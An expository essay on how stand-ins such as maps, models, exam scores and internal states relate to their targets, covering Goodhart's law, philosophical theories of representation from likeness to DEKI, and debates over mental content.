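# Proxies and representations as stand-ins for the things they represent

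## What is it for one thing to stand in for another?

A stand-in is anything that somebody uses in place of another thing, called its target, to reason about, measure, control or value that target. Maps stand in for cities, exam scores for what pupils know, and laboratory mice for human patients. Some stand-ins are inside a head or a machine, such as a memory of the way home or the internal state of a trained neural network. Philosophers, statisticians, economists and psychologists have all studied how stand-ins relate to their targets, though they mostly use different terms and consider different ways that stand-ins fail. They share the question of whether a stand-in can ever do everything that its target would do.

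### Doing without the target

In 1991 the philosopher Chris Swoyer coined the term *surrogative reasoning* for studying a representation to draw conclusions about what it represents. One of his examples was a scale model of an aircraft in a wind tunnel. Engineers blow air over the model, take measurements, and use them to draw conclusions about the full-size aircraft, which may not exist yet.

NASA and Boeing recently used a model to stand in for a long, thin airliner wing. Such wings reduce drag and save fuel, but they bend easily and can flutter, which happens when airflow excites the wing's natural frequencies and the oscillations grow until the structure may fail. No wind tunnel can hold a full-sized airliner, so the engineers mounted a model of half an aircraft on the wall of a tunnel with a test section 16 feet high and 16 feet wide. The model had a single 13-foot wing with ten movable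 panels along its rear edge. In 2024 they took baseline readings and used them to refine their computer simulations, which also stand in for the wing. In 2025 they tried new configurations of the panels, and the model wing shook far less in gusts.

These are all facts about the model, and inferring anything about the airliner from them takes further knowledge. Engineers give the model the same proportions as the airliner and try to match certain ratios, including the Mach number (air speed relative to the speed of sound) and the Reynolds number (inertial forces in the flow relative to viscous ones). The Reynolds number is hard to match at small scale, so some wind tunnels use pressurised or very cold gas. If the wing of a one-tenth scale model bends by a centimetre, engineers can't conclude from that alone that the real wing will bend by a centimetre, or by ten.

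An exam score stands in for knowledge that already exists but would take too long to assess directly. An admissions officer cannot spend a month with each applicant finding out how much chemistry they know, but she can use scores to compare thousands of applicants after each has written for a few hours. Similarly, someone who hears that a bridge has closed can use a mental map of the town to try out other routes and reject them without walking any of them.

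*Surrogative reasoning in the sciences* (El Skaf, Felline and colleagues, 2024) lists the reasons why scientists use surrogates. The target may be too far away (a black hole), too small (an elementary particle), too complex (the earth's climate), too expensive to build (a full-scale bridge), or too dangerous or unethical to experiment on. The paper also points out that when scientists can't access the target, they can't check their conclusions about it. According to the paper, it is still unclear what justifies replacing the target with a surrogate. The admissions officer, unlike someone studying black holes, can check her conclusions by waiting a year to see how her students do.

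### Targets, representations and proxies

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) describes the target of a representation as the part or aspect of the world that the representation is about. The target of a chemistry score, for example, is only one aspect of the pupil, their knowledge of chemistry. If a school cannot decide whether its exam is meant to measure knowledge, diligence or readiness for university, there is no settled answer to whether the scores are a good proxy.

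A representation is a stand-in that is about its target and can therefore be accurate or inaccurate. The philosopher Contessa, in *Representation, Interpretation, and Surrogative Reasoning*, distinguishes this from mere labelling by comparing the logo of the London Underground with a map of it. Both denote the network, but a traveller can use only the map to work out how to get from Holborn to Finsbury Park. For Contessa, a thing is an "epistemic representation" of a target for a certain user if that user can draw valid inferences from it about the target. An inference is valid, roughly, if it follows from the map on its standard interpretation, and sound if its conclusion is also true of the network. Because the definition includes a user, nothing represents anything by itself on this view. That leaves a puzzle about states inside a brain or a neural network, which nobody reads the way a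 traveller reads a map.

A proxy is a measurable stand-in that people use to judge or steer a target that is hard to observe. Some proxies are also representations, but a thing can be one without being the other. A lender may use postcodes as a proxy for income, and they may work well enough, but a postcode does not represent income, so a rich man's postcode is not mistaken when he lives on a poor street. An exam score is both a proxy for what a student knows and a representation of it, so a lucky guesser's score misrepresents what he knows. The Underground map is a representation that hardly anyone uses as a proxy.

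### Copies and errors

A representation need not be a copy of the thing it represents, and a closer copy is not always a better representation. Lewis Carroll and Jorge Luis Borges both made fun of the idea that it is. In Carroll's *Sylvie and Bruno Concluded* (1893), mapmakers make a map at a scale of a mile to the mile. Farmers object that it would shut out the sunlight, so the people use the country itself as its own map and find that it does nearly as well. In Borges's *On Exactitude in Science* (1946), cartographers make a map as large as their empire, and later generations abandon it.

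A map is useful mostly because it leaves things out, and leaving things out need not make it false. A map the size of the country would have all the difficulties that made people want a map. Contessa calls a representation completely faithful if all the valid inferences from it are sound. The current Underground map may well meet that standard, although travellers can't learn from it how a station is laid out inside or how far apart two stations are. Asking whether a stand-in can do everything its target would do is therefore worthwhile only when someone has named a purpose, and the question is whether the stand-in can do everything that purpose requires. If the question were whether the stand-in duplicates its target, the answer would be uninteresting and the duplicate mostly useless.

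Errors do not stop a thing from representing either. A traveller using a 1930s map of the London Underground would infer that no direct train runs between Euston and Oxford Circus, but the Victoria line now connects them. The old map can misrepresent today's network only because it represents that network. A 1930s map of the Paris Métro does not misrepresent London's network, because it does not represent it at all. Similarly, Thomson's early model of the atom was wrong but was still a model of the atom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes it a condition on any theory of representation that an inaccurate representation still counts as a representation.

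The harm done by the map's errors depends partly on who is using it. Contessa observes that a traveller who knows how old the map is will not conclude from a missing line that there is no train, and can still rely on much of the rest.

Representation also works in only one direction. A photograph of cracks in an aeroplane's wing represents the wing, but the wing does not represent the photograph. Likeness, however, is mutual, and the philosopher Nelson Goodman raised this difference as one of his objections to explaining representation by likeness.

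### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Consulting a railway map doesn't change the railway. But people also act on stand-ins, reward each other according to them and try to increase them. The best-known warning about this comes from a 1975 article on British monetary policy, in which the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

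Suppose a central bank notices that the quantity of money and the level of prices have moved together for years. It decides to hold prices down by keeping the quantity of money on a fixed path. Banks and their customers respond, perhaps by shifting funds into accounts that the official count of money leaves out, and the quantity of money and prices stop moving together. The count may still be exact, but the bank can no longer use it to infer the level of prices.

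The version that most people know is a generalisation by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, from a 1997 paper on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She took the law from Keith Hoskin, who had put it in nearly the same words a year earlier in a chapter on accountability. (In the slogan "target" means a goal that somebody sets. That is almost the reverse of the sense above, since the goal in the slogan is the stand-in, and the thing it stands for does not appear at all.)

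The slogan differs from Goodhart's original in meaning as well as style. Goodhart wrote about a regularity, which is a relation between two quantities, whereas the slogan is about a single measure. In his sentence, the trouble starts when an authority uses the relation to control something. In the slogan, it starts when the measure becomes a goal, which also covers teachers, hospitals and anyone else judged by a number. Goodhart also hedged his claim with "will tend to", which the slogan leaves out.

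The hedge is worth keeping because the slogan is false as a universal claim. A stopwatch remains a good measure of how fast a runner is even when her goal is to lower her time over ten kilometres. We still need to find out which measures fail, and under what kind of pressure.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, had a similar idea, probably earlier. Jeff Rodamar has argued that Campbell came first because versions of Campbell's law go back to 1969, though one of its best-known statements dates from 1976. Campbell held that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the processes it is meant to monitor. He gave the example of school achievement tests, which he thought may be good indicators as long as teachers aim at general competence. Once the scores become the goal of teaching,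 they lose their value as indicators and the teaching gets worse.

That last clause goes beyond both Goodhart's sentence and Strathern's. A score can become uninformative while pupils learn as much as ever, so Campbell's claim that pupils are also worse off needs its own evidence. None of these sentences specifies a mechanism, and there are several.

### Aboutness, sufficiency and robustness

People who ask whether something can fully stand in for its target may be asking about aboutness, sufficiency or robustness, and they often misunderstand each other when they argue as a result. *Aboutness* is the relation that makes one thing rather than another the stand-in's target. A stand-in has *sufficiency* for a purpose if, once someone knows the stand-in, nothing more about the target would matter for that purpose. It has *robustness* if it continues to match the target when someone selects,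 acts or optimises on the basis of it.

A stand-in can be about something without being sufficient for decisions that depend on it. Suppose a tenant checks a thermometer in their flat to decide whether to put on a pullover, but the needle has jammed at 20 degrees. The reading is still about the air in the flat, which is why it is wrong on a freezing night, but the tenant can learn nothing from it. Accuracy is distinct from both aboutness and sufficiency. A thermometer that always reads five degrees too high is never right, yet a tenant who knows of the fault can subtract five and decide just as well as with a perfect one.

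Now suppose she has no thermometer and can see only the neighbour's, through a window. The two flats share a boiler and have had the same temperature every day for years. The neighbour's reading is about the neighbour's air, but it is all she needs to decide about the pullover, so it is sufficient for her purpose without being about her flat. If she then switches on an electric heater, her flat warms up, the neighbour's does not, and the reading is no longer any use to her, even though nobody has tampered with it. The match was not robust because it depended on a common cause, and the heater warms only one of the flats.

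Cheating can also make a stand-in fail. Suppose the tenant's own thermometer is working again, and the landlord must by contract keep it at 20 degrees. He hangs a small lamp beneath it, so the reading stays at 20 while the flat goes cold. The reading fails only in robustness, because it is still about the air in the flat (the tenant can complain that it is false) and it was also sufficient for her until the lamp arrived.

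A stand-in can also be robust without being sufficient. If a thermometer has only one mark, at freezing point, its mercury will be on the correct side of that mark however someone heats or cools the flat, but it won't help them decide whether 17 degrees calls for a pullover. Without the mark or anyone to look at it, there is still a column of mercury that rises and falls with the air temperature. Philosophers disagree about whether that column is about anything.

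### Reading, steering, maximising and valuing

How much of this a stand-in needs depends on how someone uses it. An admissions officer who looks through last year's scores is *reading* them. She changes neither the scores nor the pupils' knowledge of chemistry, so she only needs the two to have been correlated under the conditions in which the pupils sat the exam.

A teacher who sees low marks on acids and teaches acids again is *steering* by the marks. He needs the marks to keep matching what the pupils know after he intervenes. They probably will, because reteaching raises the marks by improving the pupils' knowledge. Handing out the answers would also have raised the marks, but without that improvement. Goodhart's remark was about steering, where an authority tries to control something by using a relation that held when nobody was trying to influence it.

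*Maximising* is more demanding. A school that maximises its scores compares everything it could do, including drilling on past papers and keeping weak pupils out of the exam, and picks whatever gives the highest scores. For some of these options, nobody has checked whether scores still track knowledge. If scores tracked knowledge under ordinary teaching, that is weak evidence that they would do so under these options.

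Finally, somebody may *value* the score for its own sake. This need not be a confusion, since people treasure a photograph of a dead friend without mistaking it for the friend. It is a confusion when someone who originally cared about the target has slid into caring about its measure instead, which researchers in accounting and management call surrogation. From outside, valuing a score can look exactly like maximising it until the score and the target can be seen to diverge. A head teacher who raised scores to improve her pupils' chemistry will stop the drilling once she learns that it taught them nothing, but one who wanted the scores themselves has no reason to stop.

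## Does likeness make something a representation of its target?

A portrait usually looks like its sitter, and a model in a wind tunnel has the shape of the aircraft. One natural view is that a stand-in represents its target because the two are alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this view at least as far back as Plato's *Republic*. The view would also explain surrogative reasoning. If the model and the aircraft share their properties, engineers who find a property in the model can expect to find it in the aircraft.

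### Goodman's objections and Putnam's ant

Goodman complained that likeness runs both ways. A related objection is that everything is exactly like itself, but hardly anything represents itself. A photograph of a cracked wing resembles itself far more closely than it resembles the wing, yet it represents the wing. In logical terms, likeness is symmetric and reflexive, and representation is neither. In 1977 the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed an account of similarity on which it need not be symmetric, but this answers only the objection about symmetry.

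Goodman also pointed out that any two things are alike in some respect. A teapot and the moon, for example, are both smaller than the sun. If any likeness were enough for representation, the teapot would represent the moon and everything else. The obvious remedy is to count only likeness in relevant respects and to a sufficient degree.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam invented a case that this remedy doesn't cover. In *Brains in a vat*, first published in 1981, an ant crawls over sand and by chance leaves a line that looks like a caricature of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill or a picture of him and didn't intend to draw him, and Putnam expects most people to agree that it has not depicted him. A passer-by could use the line as a picture of Churchill, but it would then represent him because of how she used it.

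The ant's line resembles every man who looks like Churchill as much as it resembles Churchill himself. If that resemblance meant the ant had drawn Churchill by accident, it would also have drawn all of those men. But a cartoonist's drawing of Churchill is not a drawing of his double, however closely the double resembles him.

Requiring relevant likeness also rules out inaccurate representations. In *Scientific Representation*, Nguyen and Frigg (2022) imagine a shipbuilder who has no plans of an ocean liner and cannot measure it, so he uses an empty barrel as a model of its hull. When he sees the liner, it is nothing like the barrel. Like the 1930s Underground map, the barrel is inaccurate but still represents its target.

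### Giere's repair

The philosopher of science Ronald Giere argued that representation involves a user as well as similarity. On his account, people use a model to represent some part of the world for some purpose. They do this by hypothesizing that the two are similar in certain respects and to certain degrees.

This deals with most of the objections. The relation has a direction, because the shipbuilder uses the barrel to make a claim about the liner, but not the reverse. His claim is false, but it is still about the liner. The ant makes no claim. Models of things that don't exist remain a difficulty, because nineteenth-century physicists who modelled the ether had no ether for their hypotheses to be about.

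On the repaired account, the barrel represents the liner because the shipbuilder proposes that they are similar, and it would represent the liner even if they were not. Actual similarity only makes the representation accurate. Giere himself called similarity the most important way in which models represent, but "probably not the only way".

Similarity has limits even as a standard of accuracy. Physicists often treat the sun as a perfect sphere, although it isn't one, because this makes the planets' orbits easier to calculate. Someone who judges models by overall likeness has to count this inaccuracy as a defect, even though it helps make the model useful.

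### Sharing a structure

The Underground map doesn't look much like tunnels, but its lines connect its dots the way the tunnels connect the stations. Some philosophers have therefore proposed that the likeness that matters is shared structure. A structure is a set of objects and the relations among them. Two structures are *isomorphic* if their objects can be paired one-to-one so that a relation holds between objects in one exactly when the corresponding relation holds between their partners in the other.

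Suppose somebody draws three dots in a row. The towns of Ashby, Barton and Colby lie along a road from west to east, and Dora, Edwin and Flo are siblings aged twelve, nine and five.

| Dots | Towns | Siblings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ashby | Dora |
| 2 | Barton | Edwin |
| 3 | Colby | Flo |
| "is left of" | "is west of" | "is older than" |

A drawing shows three dots in a row, numbered 1 to 3 from left to right. Three towns lie along a road, with Ashby furthest west, then Barton, then Colby. Among three siblings, Dora is the oldest, then Edwin, then Flo. The drawing is isomorphic to both the towns and the siblings, and nothing about the dots makes them a map of the road instead of a chart of the family. The towns are also isomorphic to the siblings, but Ashby does not represent Dora.

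A scientific model can have the same structure as something it doesn't represent. A swinging pendulum and an electric circuit with a capacitor and a coil have the same mathematical structure, so an equation that fits one also fits the other. Similarly, mathematicians studied Hilbert spaces before physicists used them in quantum theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that we would have to conclude that Hilbert invented quantum mechanics if having the same structure (isomorphism) were enough for representation.

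Isomorphism is also symmetric and reflexive, and if representation required it, an inaccurate model would not be a model at all. Structuralists have tried looser mappings, many of which are not symmetric, but everything still maps onto itself. Most of the remaining problems disappear if, as in Giere's repair, a user proposes that the model and the target share a structure. But then the proposal determines what the target is, and the isomorphism determines only whether the proposal is true.

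Another difficulty is that a target such as a family is not a set-theoretic structure until somebody chooses which objects and relations to consider. Ordering the three siblings by height gives a different structure from linking those who share a bedroom. A mathematician showed in 1928 how much depends on that choice.

### Newman's objection to Russell

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that we know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions. For example, someone who hears notes of different pitch can infer that their causes form a series in some respect that corresponds to pitch, but she cannot know what that respect is like in itself. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, the mathematician Newman (1928) replied that knowing only this structure would amount to knowing almost nothing about that world.

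His argument goes as follows.

1. Russell's knowledge of the unperceived world amounts to this: there is some relation R such that the objects in the world have structure W with respect to R. We know nothing else about R.
2. A relation, on Russell's own definition, is just the class of all the pairs (or longer lists) of objects that it holds between.
3. Take any collection with the same number of objects as W. Pair its members with the objects in W, and let R hold between two members whenever their partners in W are related.
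4. This R exists, and it gives the collection structure W. So the statement in step 1 is true of every collection of the right size.

A spoon, the moon and Napoleon's hat have the same structure as the towns under the relation "spoon and moon, moon and hat, spoon and hat". This list is a relation by Russell's definition. So if we learn only that three things have this structure under some relation, we learn only that there are three of them.

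Russell's defenders could say that a mere list is a fictitious relation and that only real ones count. Newman answered that real relations are just as easy to find. Suppose R has to link one object to each of three others and link no other pair. If we label the objects a, α, β and γ, then "has a label from a different alphabet" is a real relation that holds between exactly those pairs. The defenders might object that this relation is trivial and insist on an important one. But they claim to know only which objects these relations hold between, and Newman saw no way to rank them by importance on that basis. Importance would have to be a basic, unanalysable feature of the world, which he thought absurd.

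Newman's result applies only to statements that there is *some* relation with a certain structure. A statement that names the relation, such as "These towns have this structure with respect to lying west of one another", is informative and could easily be false. Newman drew this lesson himself, and said that Russell would have to admit direct knowledge of at least one relation, such as causal proximity. Readers have generally taken Russell's letter to Newman of 24 April 1928 as a concession, although Landini (2017), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that a crucial "not" is missing from the text.

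So the structure of the drawing can't determine which relation among the towns corresponds to "left of". Something else has to connect "left of" with "west of", and until something does, the drawing fits any three things.

### Putnam's permutation argument

Putnam applied similar reasoning to words. Suppose the only animals in a house are a cat named Tibbles, who is asleep, and a dog named Rex, who is awake. We can swap the two animals in the interpretation of the language while leaving the animals themselves where they are.

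1. The name "Tibbles" now refers to Rex, and "Rex" refers to Tibbles.
2. Each predicate now applies to whatever the swap puts in place of the things it used to apply to. "Is a cat" and "is asleep" used to apply to Tibbles, so they now apply to Rex. "Is a dog" and "is awake" now apply to Tibbles.
3. "Tibbles is asleep" was true. It is still true, because "Tibbles" refers to Rex and Rex is one of the things to which "is asleep" now applies. "Rex is a cat" was false, and is still false.

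The method works for any number of objects. Let π be a permutation, a rule that sends each object to an object so that no two go to the same one and none is left out. Let a name that referred to a now refer to π(a), and let a predicate that applied to the members of a set F now apply to the members of π(F), the set of everything π sends members of F to. Then π(a) is in π(F) exactly when a is in F, so "a is F" keeps its truth value. The same holds for relations and for sentences built with "not", "and" or "every". PhilPapers' *The model theoretic argument* summarises a version in which "cat" might turn out to apply to cherries.

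So the truth values of all our sentences together do not determine what any of our words refer to. The permutation argument starts from the truth values our sentences already have and does not change them, so it gives no reason to think that a false theory could come out true.

In *Realism and Reason*, Putnam (1977) asks whether an ideal theory, one that is consistent, elegant and in agreement with every observation, could still be false. He assumes that the world has infinitely many pieces and that the theory implies there are infinitely many things. A theorem of logic then guarantees that the theory has a mathematical model with exactly as many objects as the world has pieces. Putnam pairs the objects with the pieces one-to-one and uses the pairing to specify which pieces each word of the theory refers to. When the words are interpreted this way, everything in the theory is true of the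 world.

*Putnam's Paradox* (van Fraassen, 1997) uses a toy theory to show how easily a theory can be made true by reinterpreting its terms. The theory's only non-logical word is "water", and it claims that, for every number N, at least N things are water and at least N things are not. If all water is made of finitely many molecules, the theory is false. But if the world contains infinitely many things, we can make the theory true by dividing them into two infinite halves and letting "water" refer to everything in one half instead of to water.

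The ambitious argument establishes only that if nothing constrained reference except the requirement that our total theory come out true, then any consistent theory would be true, as long as the world contained enough things. Putnam concluded that it makes no sense to suppose that an ideal theory might be false. He thought it absurd that "cat" might refer to cherries, and he took such indeterminacy to be a consequence of metaphysical realism, his name for the view that even an ideal theory could be false.

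### Causes, natural classes and "just more theory"

The natural reply is that reference has other constraints. On a causal theory, "cat" refers to cats because cats, not cherries, are at the start of the causal chains that lead to our uses of the word. Putnam had already objected in 1977 that "causes" is also a word and needs a referent as much as "cat" does. Suppose we add to our theory the sentence "'Cat' refers to whatever stands in the right causal relation to our use of it." A permutation reinterprets "refers" and "causal" along with everything else, so the new sentence also comes out true. Philosophers call this the "just more theory" objection, because it treats the proposed constraint as another piece of theory to be reinterpreted.

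Lewis (1984), in an earlier paper also called *Putnam's Paradox*, answered that a constraint is different from a description of it. An interpretation must conform to the constraint itself, and making the sentence that describes the constraint true is not enough. A fence keeps sheep in a field whatever the farmer means by "fence". Likewise, if causation ties "cat" to cats, it does so whatever anybody says about causation.

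Lewis, following Michael Devitt, also explained why Putnam can seem to win anyway. Whenever a philosopher describes a constraint on reference, a sceptic can ask what gives the words of that description their reference, and can ask the same about every further answer. The constraint she first described may still be the correct one, even though the sceptic can always ask another question.

This response to the rejoinder seems correct. Putnam's arguments show that we can't fix what our words refer to merely by saying more, but it doesn't follow that nothing fixes it. Lewis's distinction still leaves open what the constraint is.

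He did not favour a causal constraint. He thought causal theories of reference often work but sometimes fail, and he preferred to put causes into the descriptions that speakers associate with words, where they do become more theory to be interpreted. The constraint he proposed, taken from G. H. Merrill, concerns the things that words refer to. Some classes, such as the class of all electrons, follow real samenesses and differences in nature. Other classes are miscellaneous, and so are some objects, such as one Lewis describes that consists of his coffee, the ink in his sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. On this view, the correct interpretation of a language strikes the best balance between making the theory true and giving its words natural referents.

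This rules out, for example, a permutation that swaps each cat for a cherry. The swapped cherries may not seem a bad referent for "cat", but "animal" must now cover dogs, horses and several hundred million cherries, and no cats. A few words might get tolerable referents under such a permutation, but the language as a whole gets poor ones.

Lewis reports that Putnam called this talk of elite classes "spooky" and "medieval-sounding". The permutation argument can't settle the metaphysical dispute over whether nature has such divisions. For stand-ins, it matters little which reply is right. Causal chains and natural classes both lie outside the pattern of marks or sentences that does the representing, so on either reply the pattern does not by itself determine what it represents.

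### Declaring a target

Perhaps something can represent a target just because we say it does. The philosophers Craig Callender and Jonathan Cohen argued in 2006 that the salt shaker on a dinner table can represent Madagascar as long as someone stipulates that it does. On their view, scientific models work the same way. Both represent things only because of people's mental states, and the serious philosophical problem is how mental states come to be about anything.

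Stipulation avoids the objections to likeness because it runs in one direction, from the representation to its target, and requires no resemblance. It may not always be enough, since Lewis Carroll's Humpty Dumpty apparently could not make "glory" mean "a nice knockdown argument" just by deciding that it did. Stipulation is more likely to work when someone at dinner uses a salt shaker to stand for something else, because the other guests will probably go along with it.

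Guests who are told that the salt shaker stands for Madagascar still can't learn anything about Madagascar from it. If the pepper mill stands for Mozambique and is to the left of the salt, a guest might infer that Madagascar lies east of Mozambique. But she needs a rule that left and right on the table stand for west and east, and someone must have put the mill in the right place. The stipulation alone included neither. Callender and Cohen reply that whether something is useful is a separate, practical question from whether it represents at all. Their position is consistent, but it doesn't explain how scientists can learn about a target from a model, which is their reason for building one.

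### Inferences as part of the definition

The philosopher Mauricio Suárez builds that feature into his account. He holds that A represents B only if A's "representational force" is directed at B and A can support specific inferences about B. The inferences may be false, so the account allows for misrepresentation. Suárez offers these only as necessary conditions. He chooses not to explain what representational force is or where the inferences come from, much like philosophers who think there is nothing deep to say about truth.

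Contessa found this too modest because it doesn't explain how a user gets from the model to a conclusion about the target. In his account, the user adopts an interpretation, taking the model to denote the target, each relevant object in the model to denote one object in the target, and each relevant property or relation in the model to denote one in the target. If a traveller takes the three dots to denote the three towns and "left of" to denote "west of", he can infer that Ashby is west of Colby. If Dora's aunt takes the same dots to denote the children and "left of" to denote "older than", she can infer that Dora is older than Flo. The interpretation specifies which objects and relations to use, a choice that isomorphism left open.

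On a strict reading, Contessa's account has difficulty with a map that shows a station nobody built, because the station's dot denotes nothing. A looser reading might allow a traveller to be wrong about that station and still use the map.

Khalifa, Millson and Risjord (2022) hold that a model represents a target if and only if people can use the model to reach scientifically justified answers to questions about the target. On this view, the justified inferences a model supports explain why it represents its target. Critics doubt that anyone can say which inferences are justified without already relying on what the parts of the model denote.

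### The DEKI account

Roman Frigg and James Nguyen proposed the DEKI account of how a user gets from facts about a model to claims about its target. The name stands for denotation, exemplification, keying-up and imputation. The account builds on Goodman and Catherine Elgin's idea that we represent a thing *as* something, the way a caricaturist represents Churchill as a bulldog.

Frigg and Nguyen hold that an object becomes a model when somebody interprets it. Their example is the Phillips–Newlyn machine, a system of tanks and pipes. It represents an economy only under an interpretation that pairs properties of the water with economic properties and sets how much money a litre of water stands for.

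Nguyen and Frigg also describe a film stunt in which a car has to jump across Tower Bridge while the two halves of the roadway are partly raised. The stunt planner imagines a sphere that moves up one inclined plane, flies across a gap and lands on another, in a vacuum, with gravity as the only force. Let l be the length of the bridge and α the angle of the planes. When the planes rise, their tips move apart to a distance of l(1 − cos α). A sphere that leaves one tip at speed v returns to the same height after travelling v² sin 2α / g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The slowest successful jump is the one for which these distances are equal, which gives

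v = √( g l (1 − cos α) / sin 2α ).

For a bridge 60 metres long with its halves at 30 degrees, the gap is about 8 metres and the sphere needs a speed of about 9.5 metres per second, or 34 kilometres per hour. But the planner wants to know about a car, and she uses the four steps of DEKI to get from the result for the sphere to a claim about the car.

She uses the model to denote this particular stunt, with the sphere standing for the car and the planes for the two halves of the roadway.

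A thing exemplifies a property if it both has the property and refers to it. A chip on a paint manufacturer's card exemplifies its colour but not its rectangular shape, though it has both. Under the planner's interpretation, the model exemplifies a minimum jump speed of 9.5 metres per second but not perfect roundness.

In *keying-up*, a key translates the properties that the model exemplifies into properties that the target might have, which need not be the same. Air resistance would slow the car but not the sphere, so a sensible key turns "9.5 metres per second is enough for the sphere" into "the car needs more than 9.5 metres per second". She might add a safety margin.

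*Imputation.* She claims that the real car has the property that came out of the key.

The claim may be wrong. Nguyen and Frigg consider a case where someone mismeasured the angle and the real one is twice the angle in the model. At 60 degrees, even the sphere would need to travel at about 18.4 metres per second (66 kilometres per hour), so a driver who trusted the original figure would land in the Thames.

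The key is the most useful addition here, because it lets a model differ from its target in known ways without every difference counting as an error. But the four conditions don't require the key to be any good. A planner who halved every speed before passing it on to the driver would satisfy them too. Millson and Risjord object that DEKI doesn't distinguish justified inferences from unjustified ones. Frigg and Nguyen could answer that they were explaining what representation is, and that people often draw bad conclusions from genuine representations. This is fair, but the planner then needs reasons from outside DEKI to trust the key, and in this case she gets them from physics.

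The stand-in's own features still matter. Once the dinner guests have agreed on it, the salt shaker denotes Madagascar just as a printed map does, and they could even invent a key for it. But if they want to know which of two ports is nearer to the capital, they need something with at least three parts whose distances from each other vary with the real distances. The map has such parts, and the guests can't give them to the salt shaker by stipulation. Someone who has already chosen a target therefore has good reason to pick a stand-in that is like it in the respects she intends to reason about.

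## What gives an internal state a target when nobody interprets it?

A stunt planner who uses a sphere to stand for a car decides what the sphere represents, but nobody decides what a state inside a brain represents. When a squirrel remembers where it buried a nut, no observer in its head examines the memory and decides that it is about the nut. Callender and Cohen's view of salt shakers and models leaves open how mental states come to be about anything. Trained neural networks raise the same question, since their internal states are long lists of numbers that nobody chose and hardly anyone looks at.

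### Standing in for what is absent

In 1991 the philosopher John Haugeland suggested looking for internal representations in creatures that have to deal with things they can't currently sense. For example, a squirrel in January can't see a nut under the snow. If it digs in the right place from memory, an internal state is guiding the digging in place of the nut. Haugeland counts that state as a representation if it also belongs to a general scheme in which similar states could stand in for other things, such as nuts buried elsewhere.

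Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio (1994) called such tasks "representation-hungry". They included tasks where the relevant things are present but share no simple physical feature. Someone who has to pick out the valuable objects in a room may choose a stamp and a violin, which don't look alike. Clark and Toribio were replying to researchers who thought brains and robots need far fewer representations than psychologists had assumed.

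### Herbert and the steam governor

One of those researchers was the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Around 1990 he argued that a robot should keep looking at the world instead of building a detailed model of it, because "the world is its own best model" and is never out of date. (The people in Carroll's story, who use the country as its own map, do much the same.)

Herbert, a robot from Brooks's laboratory, collected drink cans from people's offices. One part of its control system drove it towards things that looked like tables. Near a table, another part was more likely to detect something shaped like a can and turn the robot to face it. The arm reached out when the robot had stopped moving, and the hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. The parts responded to the situations that other parts had brought about, without exchanging information about what they had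 detected.

The philosopher Tim van Gelder made a related argument in 1995 about the governor that James Watt used to keep steam engines at a steady speed. The engine turns a spindle that carries two hinged arms with metal balls on their ends. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When it slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens. Let θ be the angle of the arms from the vertical, ω the engine's speed, n a constant for the gearing, l the length of the arms, g the acceleration due to gravity and r a constant for friction. Then

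d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt.

Van Gelder thought that the equations for a Watt governor's arms and the engine explain how the two influence each other, and that calling the arms' angle a representation of the engine's speed adds nothing. At a constant speed the arms settle where cos θ = g / (l n²ω²), where g is gravitational acceleration, l is the length of the arms and nω is the speed of the spindle. Arms 30 centimetres long settle at about 34 degrees if the spindle turns once a second, and at about 55 degrees if it turns 1.2 times a second, so an engineer could work out the speed from the angle. But while the speed is changing, the arms lag behind it, and they also change it by moving the valve.

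Clark and Toribio's category suggests the reply that neither machine has a representation-hungry task. The engine is always there to move the arms, and Herbert reached only for cans that were in front of it. The examples show that sensible behaviour is not enough evidence of an internal representation, but not that a squirrel could find a buried nut without one.

### The job description challenge

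In *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey (2007) asks what a physical state has to do inside a system to serve as a representation. He calls this the *job description challenge*. It differs from the question of what gives a representation its particular content, which arises only if the state is a representation.

Ramsey thinks that many of the states neuroscientists call representations fail the challenge. He sees them as relays, which respond reliably to some stimulus and cause other things to happen. Akagi points out in *Representation Re-construed* that the reasoning used to treat a frog's fly-detecting cells as representations would also cover a Venus flytrap's prey-detecting mechanism. Akagi's solution is to reserve the term for systems that we regard as organisms, but this does not explain what the state does for the organism by representing.

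Ramsey contrasts two imaginary driverless cars on an S-shaped track. One has rods sticking out of its sides, and when the wall pushes a rod in, the steering wheel turns away from that wall. The other car contains a groove with the same shape as the track. A rudder moves along the groove as the car moves forward, and the front wheels turn with the rudder. For Ramsey, the rods are only relays, but the groove is part of a model of the track, and the car gets through the track because the two shapes match. He accepts states that work like the groove as representations, and leaves to research how many of them exist in brains.

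### Causes and the disjunction problem

In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues reported that some fibres in a frog's optic nerve respond best to small dark objects moving across its view. Frogs snap at flies, but also at pellets flicked past them. Philosophers have since used the frog to test theories of content. If the state that triggers the snap is about flies, a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake.

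On the simplest causal theory, a state represents whatever causes it. Both flies and pellets cause the frog's state, so the state represents flies or pellets, and the frog is right both times. Anything that seems to cause an error counts as part of what the state represents, so the state can never be wrong. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* adds that the problem isn't limited to errors. If Mick's talk about his childhood dog reminds Scott of his cat, Scott's thought about the cat isn't about that talk, even though the talk caused it.

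Fred Dretske started from a stricter relation that he called indication. A state indicates a fact if, given the state and normal background conditions, the probability of the fact is one. In a neighbourhood where only people ring doorbells, a ringing bell indicates that someone is at the door. It would no longer indicate this if people made doorbells out of nuts and squirrels started ringing them. A state can't indicate something false, so Dretske needed more than indication to explain how a representation can be false.

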